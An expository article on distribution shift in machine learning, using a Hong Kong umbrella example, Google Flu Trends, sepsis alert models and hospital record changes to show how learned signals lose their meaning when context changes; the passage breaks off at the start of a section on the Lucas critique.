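# Distribution shift from changed context: when a learned signal stops meaning what it meant

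## What it means for a signal to change its meaning

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor learned from and the data it is later used on. A predictor is any model that maps observed inputs to a forecast or a classification, such as a spam filter or a program that reads X-rays. Its inputs are signals, written X, and it predicts the outcome, written Y. Many shifts do little damage, but a shift causes trouble when a signal that used to go with an outcome stops going with it because the circumstances that linked them have changed. Those circumstances are the context, written C, and a predictor often has no access to them.

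People mostly open umbrellas against rain, so a program that looks at street photographs could learn to infer the weather from them. Radio Free Asia's *How the umbrella became a Hong Kong protest symbol* recounts how pro-democracy demonstrators held up umbrellas against police pepper spray in 2014, and the protests became known as the Umbrella Movement. TIME reported that on the morning of 12 June 2019, people around the city's legislature opened umbrellas because rain had started to fall, and within hours they had turned them sideways against tear gas and pepper spray. By August, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), protesters were also using umbrellas to block CCTV cameras and to hide people who were removing railings. They shouted "it's raining!" when they wanted others to bring umbrellas, so a program that listened for talk of rain would have done no better than one that looked for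 umbrellas.

The weather program is hypothetical and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. The change in how people used umbrellas is real.

### The example in numbers

Suppose the predictor gets one photograph of a street each day, registers whether umbrellas are up, and has to decide whether it is raining. On ordinary days it rains with probability 0.2. Umbrellas appear in 90% of the photographs from rainy days and in 5% of those from dry days. (The 5% has a basis: people in Hong Kong also carry umbrellas for shade in summer, as Quartz noted during the 2014 protests.) Bayes' rule turns the chance of the signal given the outcome into the chance of the outcome given the signal:

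$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{umbrellas}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.18}{0.22} \approx 0.82$$

On protest days the probability of rain is still 0.2, but umbrellas appear in 95% of rainy photographs and 90% of dry ones. The same calculation now puts the probability of rain, given an umbrella, at 0.19/0.91, or about 0.21. This is barely higher than the 0.2 one would estimate without looking at the photograph.

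Umbrellas are at least as common in rain on a protest day as on any other day, but on a protest day they are also common in dry weather. On ordinary days they are 18 times as likely in rain as in dry weather (0.9 against 0.05), while on protest days the ratio is about 1.06. A signal is informative only if this ratio differs from 1, so it can lose its meaning entirely just by becoming more common when the outcome is absent.

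From ordinary days, a predictor would learn that umbrellas mean rain and no umbrellas mean dry weather. This rule is wrong on rainy days without umbrellas (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02) and on dry days with them (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04), for a total of 6% of days. On protest days, the same two errors have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.72, so the rule is wrong 73% of the time. Always answering "dry" would be wrong on 20% of days in either context, so during a protest the learned rule is much worse than ignoring the photographs. The predictor's output would not reveal the problem, since it would still give an 82% chance of rain whenever umbrellas were up.

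### Three kinds of shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as a difference between the joint distribution of X and Y in training and in use. A joint distribution can be factored as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), and the standard categories of shift are defined by which factor changed and which stayed the same.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a picture editor selects photographs for their umbrellas, regardless of the weather, until 60% of the collection shows them. Rain still appears in 82% of the photographs with umbrellas and about 3% of those without, so P(Y|X) has not changed. But the error of the rule that predicts rain from umbrellas doubles to 12%, because most of its mistakes are on photographs with umbrellas and the collection now has many more of those.

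Label shift, which older papers call prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In the umbrella example, a wetter season would cause it. Suppose P(rain) rises to 0.5 and people keep their habits, so umbrellas still appear in 90% of rainy photographs and 5% of dry ones. The rule is then wrong on 7.5% of days.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same signal implies a different chance of the outcome. When the change happens over time, it is usually called concept drift. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, the word "concept" comes from early artificial intelligence work, in which a program had mastered a concept such as "circle" if it could pick out the circles. If the concept changed, so did the right answers. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses "concept shift"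 in a similar sense, for changes in the definitions of labels (a label is the true outcome for a case, once observed). Its examples include diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names for soft drinks in different parts of the United States. The formula also covers the umbrellas at the Hong Kong protest, where the chance of rain given an umbrella changed but the definition of rain did not.

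The same chapter also gives the limiting case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. The old and new settings then can't be told apart from the inputs alone, and no method can learn a reliable classifier without an assumption about how the two are related.

| Situation | P(rain) | P(umbrellas) | P(rain given umbrellas) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
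| Ordinary days | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 6% |
| Editor's selection (covariate shift) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 12% |
| Wetter season (label shift) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 7.5% |
| Protest days (concept shift) | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 73% |

The kind of shift does not determine whether it is harmful. A shift is harmful if it raises the predictor's error beyond a tolerance set in advance, and benign otherwise. With a tolerance of 10%, the wetter season is benign and the editor's selection is harmful, even though only the wetter season changed what umbrellas imply about rain.

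### Where the categories overlap

The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap. In the wetter season nobody behaved differently, yet P(rain|umbrellas) rose from 0.82 to 0.95, which also counts as concept shift under the formula. Bayes' rule computes P(Y|X) from P(X|Y) and P(Y), so changing P(Y) alone nearly always changes P(Y|X). Dive into Deep Learning notes an exception when the signal completely determines the outcome. If everyone opened an umbrella in rain and nobody did in dry weather, umbrellas would mean rain with certainty in any season, and the wetter season would count as both label shift and covariate shift.

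Moreno-Torres and colleagues deal with the overlap by separating problems by causal direction. In some problems the signal X causes the outcome Y; in their example, a credit card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In others Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms. They allow covariate shift only where X causes Y and label shift only where Y causes X. They define concept shift for both directions, as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed if X causes Y, and as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed if Y causes X.

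Rain causes people to carry umbrellas, so the umbrella predictor belongs with the symptoms. On this scheme, the wetter season is purely a label shift. The protest is a clear concept shift, since P(rain) stayed at 0.2 while the chance of umbrellas in each kind of weather changed. The editor's selection fits less well. Choosing photographs by their umbrellas alters both P(Y) and P(X|Y), so it falls into a residual class for shifts in which both factors move. The scheme is clearer, but it requires knowing the direction of cause before naming the shift. The clarity usually justifies that requirement. In the wetter season, a forecaster could keep everything learned about umbrellas and correct only the base rate of rain, whereas during a protest the base rate still holds but the knowledge about umbrellas does not.

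Published definitions of these terms are not always consistent. One definition of covariate shift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected requires P(Y|X) to *differ*, the reverse of the usual meaning. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) takes its definitions from Moreno-Torres and colleagues but misprints label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, when it is P(X|Y) that stays fixed. The misprinted formula describes covariate shift instead. P(Y) is the sum of P(Y|X)P(X) over the values of X, so if P(Y) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed, P(X) must have changed. In the table, the misprinted formula fits the editor's collection but not the wetter season.

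Researchers also disagree about how often the pure types occur. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in which both factors change are rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Groh holds that most real shifts are mixed in this way. Neither supports the claim with a count. The umbrella case gives some support to Groh's view, at least for anyone who works with P(X) and P(Y|X), as most predictors do. The protest changed both at once, lowering P(rain|umbrellas) from 0.82 to 0.21 and raising P(umbrellas) from 0.22 to 0.91. When people start using an object for a different purpose, how often it appears usually changes too.

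### When the context is hidden

Groh's larger complaint is that all these categories describe symptoms. Two data sets differ because something changed in how the world produced the data or how somebody collected them. He uses "context" to mean these upstream factors, the ones a person would recognise as meaningful. Kellis, in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for healthcare, shows the same idea in a diagram where the domain (such as the hospital) is itself a variable that influences the others.

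Treating context as a variable makes it possible to write down exactly what a predictor learns when it cannot observe it. The chance of the outcome given the signal is the joint probability of the two divided by the probability of the signal. Split the joint probability by context, and then split each part again:

$$P(Y\mid X) = \frac{\sum_c P(Y, X, c)}{P(X)} = \sum_c P(Y\mid X, c)\,\frac{P(X, c)}{P(X)} = \sum_c P(Y\mid X, c)\,P(c\mid X)$$

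So the learned relationship is an average of the relationships within each context, weighted by P(C|X), the probability of each context given the signal. That probability differs from how common the context is overall. Umbrellas are about four times as frequent on protest days as on ordinary days, so a photograph with umbrellas is some evidence of a protest.

If protests fall on 1% of days, they account for 0.01 × 0.91 / (0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.22), or about 4%, of the days with umbrellas. The pooled value of P(rain|umbrellas) is then 0.04 × 0.21 + 0.96 × 0.82, or about 0.79. A predictor trained on this data would be almost the same as one trained on data without protests. If protests fall on 50% of days, they account for 81% of the days with umbrellas, and the pooled value drops to 0.33. Once protests fall on more than about 21% of days, rain is less likely than not on a day with umbrellas.

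Between the quiet period and the turbulent one, the proportion of protest days changed, but the relationship between umbrellas and rain stayed the same within each type of day. A predictor that receives only X faces a concept shift, because umbrellas now go with rain 33% of the time, down from 79%. A predictor that receives both X and C faces a covariate shift, because P(Y|X,C) is unchanged and only the distribution of its inputs is different. Whether a signal's meaning has changed therefore depends on both the world and what the predictor observes.

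Adding the context as an input does not settle everything, because real data are limited. According to Kellis, covariate shift is harmless in principle if P(Y|X) is unchanged and the training data could have contained every input that turns up later. Under those conditions, a flexible enough method with unlimited data will reach the lowest possible error. But a thousand days of training data with protests on 1% of them would include only about nine photographs of umbrellas at a protest. The predictor would have to learn about that combination from those nine, and if there had been no protests, it would have no examples to learn from.

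The idea that an unobserved circumstance can determine what a signal means is an old one in machine learning. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, used it as the basis for a family of learning algorithms that can reuse what they learned when an earlier context returns. They note that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa, and that rules for predicting the weather may vary with the season. They also describe an actual system that learned to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to underloaded ones. The system could observe only the lengths of the queues for processors and disks. What a given queue length implied about overload depended on how heavily the work used disks or memory, which the system did not measure. The mix of work varied over time, and similar mixes could return.

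### Why a held-out test does not reveal the problem

Machine learning developers usually check a predictor with a held-out test, in which they set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part they set aside. This test is good at detecting a predictor that has memorised its examples instead of learning a pattern. However, it cannot detect that a predictor depends on a context, because the random split puts the same mixture of contexts in both parts.

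The umbrella rule easily passes a held-out test. Its error is 6% on a test set without protests. With protests on 1% of days, the error is 0.99 × 6% plus 0.01 × 73%, or 6.7%. In a test of a thousand days, that means about 67 mistakes instead of the expected 60, and chance alone moves such a count by seven or eight. More data would give a more precise estimate of the error, but 6.7% would look no more alarming. That figure would also be correct for a future with protests on 1% of days. If protests occur on half of days, the error is close to 40%.

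Held-out tests can also favour the fragile signal. Suppose a second rule looks for wet pavement and errs on 7% of days, whether or not there is a protest. The umbrella rule errs on 6.7% of days in the test, so any developer who chooses by test error will deploy it. Training favours it for the same reason, since it reduces average error on data with the same mixture of contexts. When almost all the data come from one context, a rule's accuracy in other contexts has little effect on that average.

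Cleverer training on the same data does not close the gap by itself, because the data lacks the necessary information. If the training period had no protests, every value of P(rain|umbrellas, protest) from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this sort of ambiguity in image recognition, using a training set in which several cues predict the right answer equally well. A network cannot learn from such data which cue is essential. They observe that neural networks often rely on whatever is easy to learn, so a network may recognise ducks by the lake behind them.

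Which cue a model learns can then depend on details unrelated to the task. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, compared two common designs of image classifier on data that contained shortcuts. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, were less likely to rely entirely on the shortcut when they were trained in smaller steps. Vision transformers, which relate all the patches of an image to one another, almost entirely ignored the image's distinctive features when a shortcut was available, particularly in versions that had no information about where each patch lay. The paper is short, and its ranking of the two designs may not carry over to other data, but the result matters for testing because the data alone did not determine which cue the models used.

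Training on data from several contexts doesn't solve the problem if nobody has labeled each case with its context. *Extracting Hidden Context* observes that methods that train on a whole data set at once tend to do badly when there are hidden changes in context, because they treat the training set as homogeneous. These methods fit the average derived above.

How much does this matter outside invented examples? Dive into Deep Learning has an account of a start-up, known to some of the textbook's authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as its healthy comparison group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, with no need to detect the disease. Any held-out portion of those samples would have contained the same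 students and the same patients, and would have confirmed the result. (The chapter also retells the story of an army tank detector that had learned to recognise shadows. It gives no source for it, and the story should not count as evidence.)

Groh reports on a study that built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images, by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by between 3% and 15% across 67 models for ImageNet and 34 for CIFAR-10. Small differences in the data apparently caused the drop, rather than sampling error or tuning to the old test set. This is evidence that a test score depends on the particular test set, even when people try hard to build a matching one. It is weaker evidence that signals change their meaning, because nobody identified a cue whose relation to the right answer had changed.

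Groh's other example is a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that the common benchmarks for facial analysis consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. On a more varied set, commercial programs that classified gender had error rates below 1% for light-skinned men and as high as 35% for dark-skinned women. The older benchmarks had concealed this because they included too few dark-skinned faces for those errors to raise the average much, just as a 73% error on protest days has little effect on the average when those days are 1% of the total.

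Exposing the dependence therefore requires information from outside the period that supplied the data. This can come from a second environment, meaning data gathered in a different context, such as another hospital or another year. A later test period works only if the context has changed by then. The information can also be knowledge that isn't in the photographs, and Groh suggests asking people with experience of the field where their signals might fail. For example, a resident of Hong Kong could have told the developers in 2015 that people used umbrellas for more than keeping off rain.

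## When outside events or new ways of measuring break a correlation

### Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google published estimates of how much flu was going around, based on what people typed into its search engine. For the United States, it predicted the percentage of doctor visits each week that were for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat), as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC collects reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers, releases a first figure six days after the week ends, and revises it for weeks as late reports arrive (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). Google's estimate was ready as soon as the week ended.

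To build the model, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best. They had only 1,152 data points to match. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Parable of Google Flu* that with so many terms and so few points, some terms were very likely to fit without having anything to do with flu. For example, the engineers had already removed searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter.

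The searches were informative because flu came in winter and because people presumably searched for flu terms mostly when they or someone near them was ill. The seasonal pattern failed first, in spring 2009, when the H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic began out of season. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google Flu Trends did not detect the first American wave. Lazer and colleagues describe this version of the model as "part flu detector, part winter detector". In September 2009, Google introduced a replacement that its engineers had developed with data from the start of the pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that it followed the second wave better.

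Lazer and colleagues found that the replacement then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. Its estimates overshot the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double the CDC's figures the following winter. It also put that winter's flu peak three weeks late.

The usual explanation at the time was the large amount of alarming news about flu in the winter of 2012–13, since healthy people who read about an illness may search for it. *Social media*, a review of new tools for tracking outbreaks, gives this explanation and adds that the model could not distinguish flu searches from searches about illnesses with similar symptoms.

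Lazer and colleagues accept that coverage may have contributed, but they doubt that one bad winter can account for two years of overestimates. They also note that the 2009 model had worked during earlier flu scares, including the one in 2009. This second argument is weaker than the first, because Google had used data from the 2009 pandemic to develop the model.

They themselves suspect changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, so someone who looked up flu in general might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses when people typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Google Flu Trends relied on how common certain searches were relative to others, so a change that steered users towards some of them could raise the estimate even if the amount of flu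 stayed the same.

The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began about two months after the first announcement. Lazer and colleagues also found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published its 45 terms, so outsiders could not check whether they included these searches. Heavy news coverage could also have increased the same searches.

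Kandula and Shaman calculated the mean squared error for each season, which averages the squares of the differences between the estimates and the CDC's final figures. It was 0.55 in 2010–11, before the changes to the search engine, and 0.35 in 2011–12, after the first of them. In 2012–13 it jumped to 5.85, more than ten times its value in any other season they studied. (This measure gives little weight to a large percentage error when there is not much flu, so it can hide a steady overestimate in a mild season.) A lasting change to the search engine could explain why the estimates stayed high for two years, but it is a less convincing explanation of why one winter was so much worse than the one before. The news coverage seems a better explanation for that difference, though both may have contributed to the errors.

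On either account, flu searches failed as a signal in the same way umbrellas did at the Hong Kong protests. Sick people kept searching for flu, but people without it began searching more. Suppose nearly all flu searches once came from people with flu, and then people without it started making just as many. A model that treats each search as evidence of illness would double its estimate even though the number of cases had not changed.

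Kandula and Shaman think critics have overstated how badly the service failed. Google's developers meant it to supplement official surveillance, and earlier comparisons, including the one by Lazer and colleagues, used the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. Kandula and Shaman instead compared Google's estimates with the CDC's first, incomplete releases. Even so, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's early numbers, excluding 2012–13.

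They then tried correcting Google's estimates with a statistical model that predicted the CDC's final figure each week from Google's new estimate and the previous three weeks of both series. This cut the mean squared error by 44% over four ordinary seasons. The corrected estimate was also more accurate than a one-week-ahead forecast from the CDC's data alone (0.22 against 0.30). In 2012–13, when the signal's meaning changed most, the correction reduced the error from 5.75 to 0.62 over the weeks tested, but the forecast without any searches was still more accurate, with an error of 0.43.

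The correction worked as well as it did because errors tended to persist from one week to the next, and the CDC's figures arrived regularly enough to reveal them. Anyone could have noticed the problem from those figures in autumn 2011, but the overestimates became widely known only in February 2013, when *Nature* reported them, about eighteen months after the run began. Google revised the model in August 2013 and again in August 2014. The last version was not a marked improvement, according to Kandula and Shaman, and Google ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason.

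### Sepsis alerts in the first months of COVID-19

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. One of the most widely used programs is the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. It combines information such as vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and medication orders into a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

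Hospitals had mostly built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 brought in many patients whose fevers and abnormal vital signs were caused by a virus. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off because nurses reported that there were too many.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, present this as a case of dataset shift. They attribute the spurious alerts to changes in the patients' demographics, and write that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". These are different claims, since a change in who the patients are may be only a covariate shift, while a change in what a fever implies is a concept shift. One author chaired the hospital committee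 that made the decision, so the account is first-hand, but the letter includes no measurement of the model's accuracy before and after.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, used a score threshold of 6, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 35% fewer patients (6,634) but 43% more alerts (1,363), so the proportion of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later it was 23%.

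Part of that rise can be explained without any change in patients' conditions, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and many relatively healthy people were no longer in the beds. Even if none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or 14%. The departure of healthier patients can therefore explain at most about five of the roughly 11 percentage points. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients whose recorded signs looked more like sepsis than those of the people in hospital three weeks before the first case.

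Those patients may have been sicker. If they had sepsis as often as earlier patients with the same signs, the model was working as before and the hospital had more sepsis cases. If instead their fevers and fast breathing came from a viral infection that was not damaging their organs, the signs had changed meaning and a larger share of the alerts were false. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their counts fit both explanations. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

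Later data make it unlikely that all the extra alerts were false. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts from March 2020 to November 2022. Of the patients who tested positive for COVID-19, 28.2% had viral sepsis, which is defined by organ damage. That figure is an average over nearly three years, so it is weak evidence of the rate in spring 2020. In the first three months of the study, 33.4% of patients with viral sepsis died, while the death rate for presumed bacterial sepsis held steady at 14.5%.

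An alert for such a patient was correct if Y, the outcome the hospital wanted to predict, was sepsis from any infection, but it was a false alarm if Y was bacterial sepsis, for which the usual response includes antibiotics. Before the pandemic, hospitals could mostly ignore this difference. The letter by Finlayson and colleagues refers specifically to bacterial sepsis, and its claim about fever is plausible under that definition because the virus had become another common cause of fever.

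The model was also imprecise in calmer times. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window for sepsis, only 7.6% of alerts were correct, and the alerts caught 14.7% of cases. Emergency departments in 2023 differ from hospital wards in 2019, but these figures suggest that Michigan's nurses may already have been dealing with many false alarms before the pandemic added more. If so, an increase in the number of alerts could have made them unbearable even if the proportion of false ones had not changed.

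In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. They measured its accuracy with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old one at every site.

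Its scores still meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% of the patients flagged in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. The gap is not surprising, since each site had its own tuned version and mix of patients, but a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

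Nurses at Michigan noticed the change within weeks because they received the alerts themselves and did not have to wait for anyone to establish which patients had sepsis. But they could directly observe only the number of alerts, so they could not tell how much accuracy the model had lost.

### New codes for the same patients

A correlation can also break when the patients haven't changed but the hospital measures or records the same things differently. Finlayson and colleagues mention blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A more sensitive test detects it at lower concentrations, so "detectable troponin" no longer means what it did with the older test.

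A more extreme case occurred in the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, which gave every clinical measurement a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied how this change would have affected predictors trained on the old records.

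Other researchers had used the same data for years but couldn't see the problem. To protect privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, so nobody could train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones. Researchers split the patients at random instead, which put records from both systems into both the training set and the test set. Nestor and colleagues got permission to use the real years. They predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days, using data from the first 24 hours of each of 21,877 intensive care stays.

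The models for each test year were retrained on all the data from earlier years. With the raw items as inputs, the AUC of a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29 from its value in the first test year. For predicting long stays, the drop was 0.10. Yearly retraining did not prevent this, because no record from before the switch contained the new codes. Most of the models did not recover quickly afterwards, although one neural network with a special treatment of missing values began to recover after about two years.

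The models' handling of missing data helps to explain the damage. For each item, the input included the last recorded value, a marker for whether staff had measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. After the switch, item 211 was empty for every patient, so a patient whose heart rate nurses had recorded all day would look, in that part of the input, like one whose heart rate nobody had taken. Heart rate still had the same relation to the risk of death, but the absence of item 211 no longer gave any information about the patient's care.

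To fix this, experts grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 categories by clinical meaning, converted the values to common units and averaged them. Items 211 and 220045 both became heart rate, and three kinds of glucose test became one glucose measurement. With these inputs, the random forest's largest drop in performance at predicting death shrank from 0.29 to 0.06, and logistic regression's from 0.13 to 0.01. Two neural networks improved less, from 0.22 to 0.13 and from 0.18 to 0.07. Grouping also raised the random forest's average AUC from 0.76 to 0.85.

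Automatic alternatives to the manual grouping did worse. Principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into fewer combined ones, performed worse than the raw items. A program that grouped items by matching their written descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped some models but not others. The manual grouping is therefore well supported, but experts would have to build a new one for another record system. The study also used only old records from one hospital. In a working hospital, staff would have known in advance about a complete change of record system and could have remapped the inputs before the models failed.

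Changes to a few inputs are easier to overlook. In October 2015 the same hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, a technical supplement to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, examined how this affected sepsis prediction. They could not get the commercial models, so they built their own from the published lists of inputs. One set followed Epic's list of more than 40 kinds of information, including diagnoses. The other followed the list of a second company, Dascena, which used only six vital signs and the patient's age. They trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on later ones, then repeated the test for Epic's list without the diagnosis codes. The AUCs were as follows:

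| Inputs and model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's list, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's list, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
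| Dascena's list, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up barely better than guessing, but without the codes its AUC fell by only 0.045. When Yang and colleagues mixed all the years together at random, including the codes raised its AUC only from 0.783 to 0.787. Anyone judging by that random test would have seen no reason to leave them out.

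Yang and colleagues conclude that the change of codes was a major cause of the decline. The table supports this conclusion for the neural network but not for logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. All six models also got worse between 2014–16 and 2017–19, including the four that did not use diagnosis codes, so something besides the codes must have changed. The commercial products may have performed differently from these replicas, and hospitals may retrain their models, which the study did not account for.

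A drop in AUC does not show how many patients are affected. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates this for another sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 intensive care patients in 2017–19, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period. The comparison does not isolate the cause of this decline.

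A change in how the hospital established the outcome probably contributed to the later decline in Boston. Yang and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection, meaning that staff ordered both antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Between the first period and the last, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, with swabs down 57% and screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, down 86%. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. Doctors the team interviewed thought mergers and partnerships had brought in different patients and changed the hospital's routines, so some patients may really have become septic later. But testing later also makes the recorded onset later, even if the illness follows the same course.

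## When people change their behaviour and the signal stops working

In the cases so far, a pandemic and a new record system changed what the signals meant, and neither had anything to do with the predictions. People can also break a correlation by acting on it. When a hospital uses a predicted risk to choose a treatment, the treatment changes the risk. Job applicants who know what employers look for have a reason to imitate it, and sometimes a new tool makes that easy.

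### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. One of the methods learned readable rules. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without.

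The rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients was true of the data, because doctors usually admitted them directly to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Outside hospital, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home, withdrawing the care that had lowered their risk.

The context here is the treatment, and the recorded death rate is an average over treatments. Suppose that patients with asthma have a 5% risk of dying if treated in intensive care and a 30% risk if sent home, and that doctors send 95% of them to intensive care (these numbers are invented). Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 6%. That would look low in one of the project's real data sets, where 10.9% of all 14,199 patients died. If the hospital therefore sends 95% of patients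 with asthma home, their death rate rises to about 29%, even though the risk under each treatment has not changed.

A held-out test would have confirmed the rule, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided not to try the networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't read the networks and so couldn't tell what similar patterns they had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same rule about asthma, but in a single weight that a person could find and change.

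Later work suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the 14,199 patients with a model that adds up separate curves for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so that a doctor can inspect each one. The model found the asthma pattern again and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the old neural network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

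The readable model was at least as accurate as the alternatives on this data set, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. An expert can easily repair it by deleting the asthma curve, as *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) does with a similar model, or by redrawing the curve so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the curve stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the hospital still doesn't know how dangerous pneumonia is for someone with asthma who stays at home. Few such patients are in the data, and it would usually be unethical to withhold care from some patients to find out, so an expert who redraws the curve is relying on judgement that can't be checked against the data.

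The case shows that a model can accurately predict who will die under existing practice and still be dangerous to rely on when changing that practice. No hospital sent patients home because of this rule, so the case gives no estimate of how many people such a model would harm.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call the general form of this argument the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to forecast the effects of untried policies. Many of these models contained a Phillips curve, in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. If that relationship were fixed, a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

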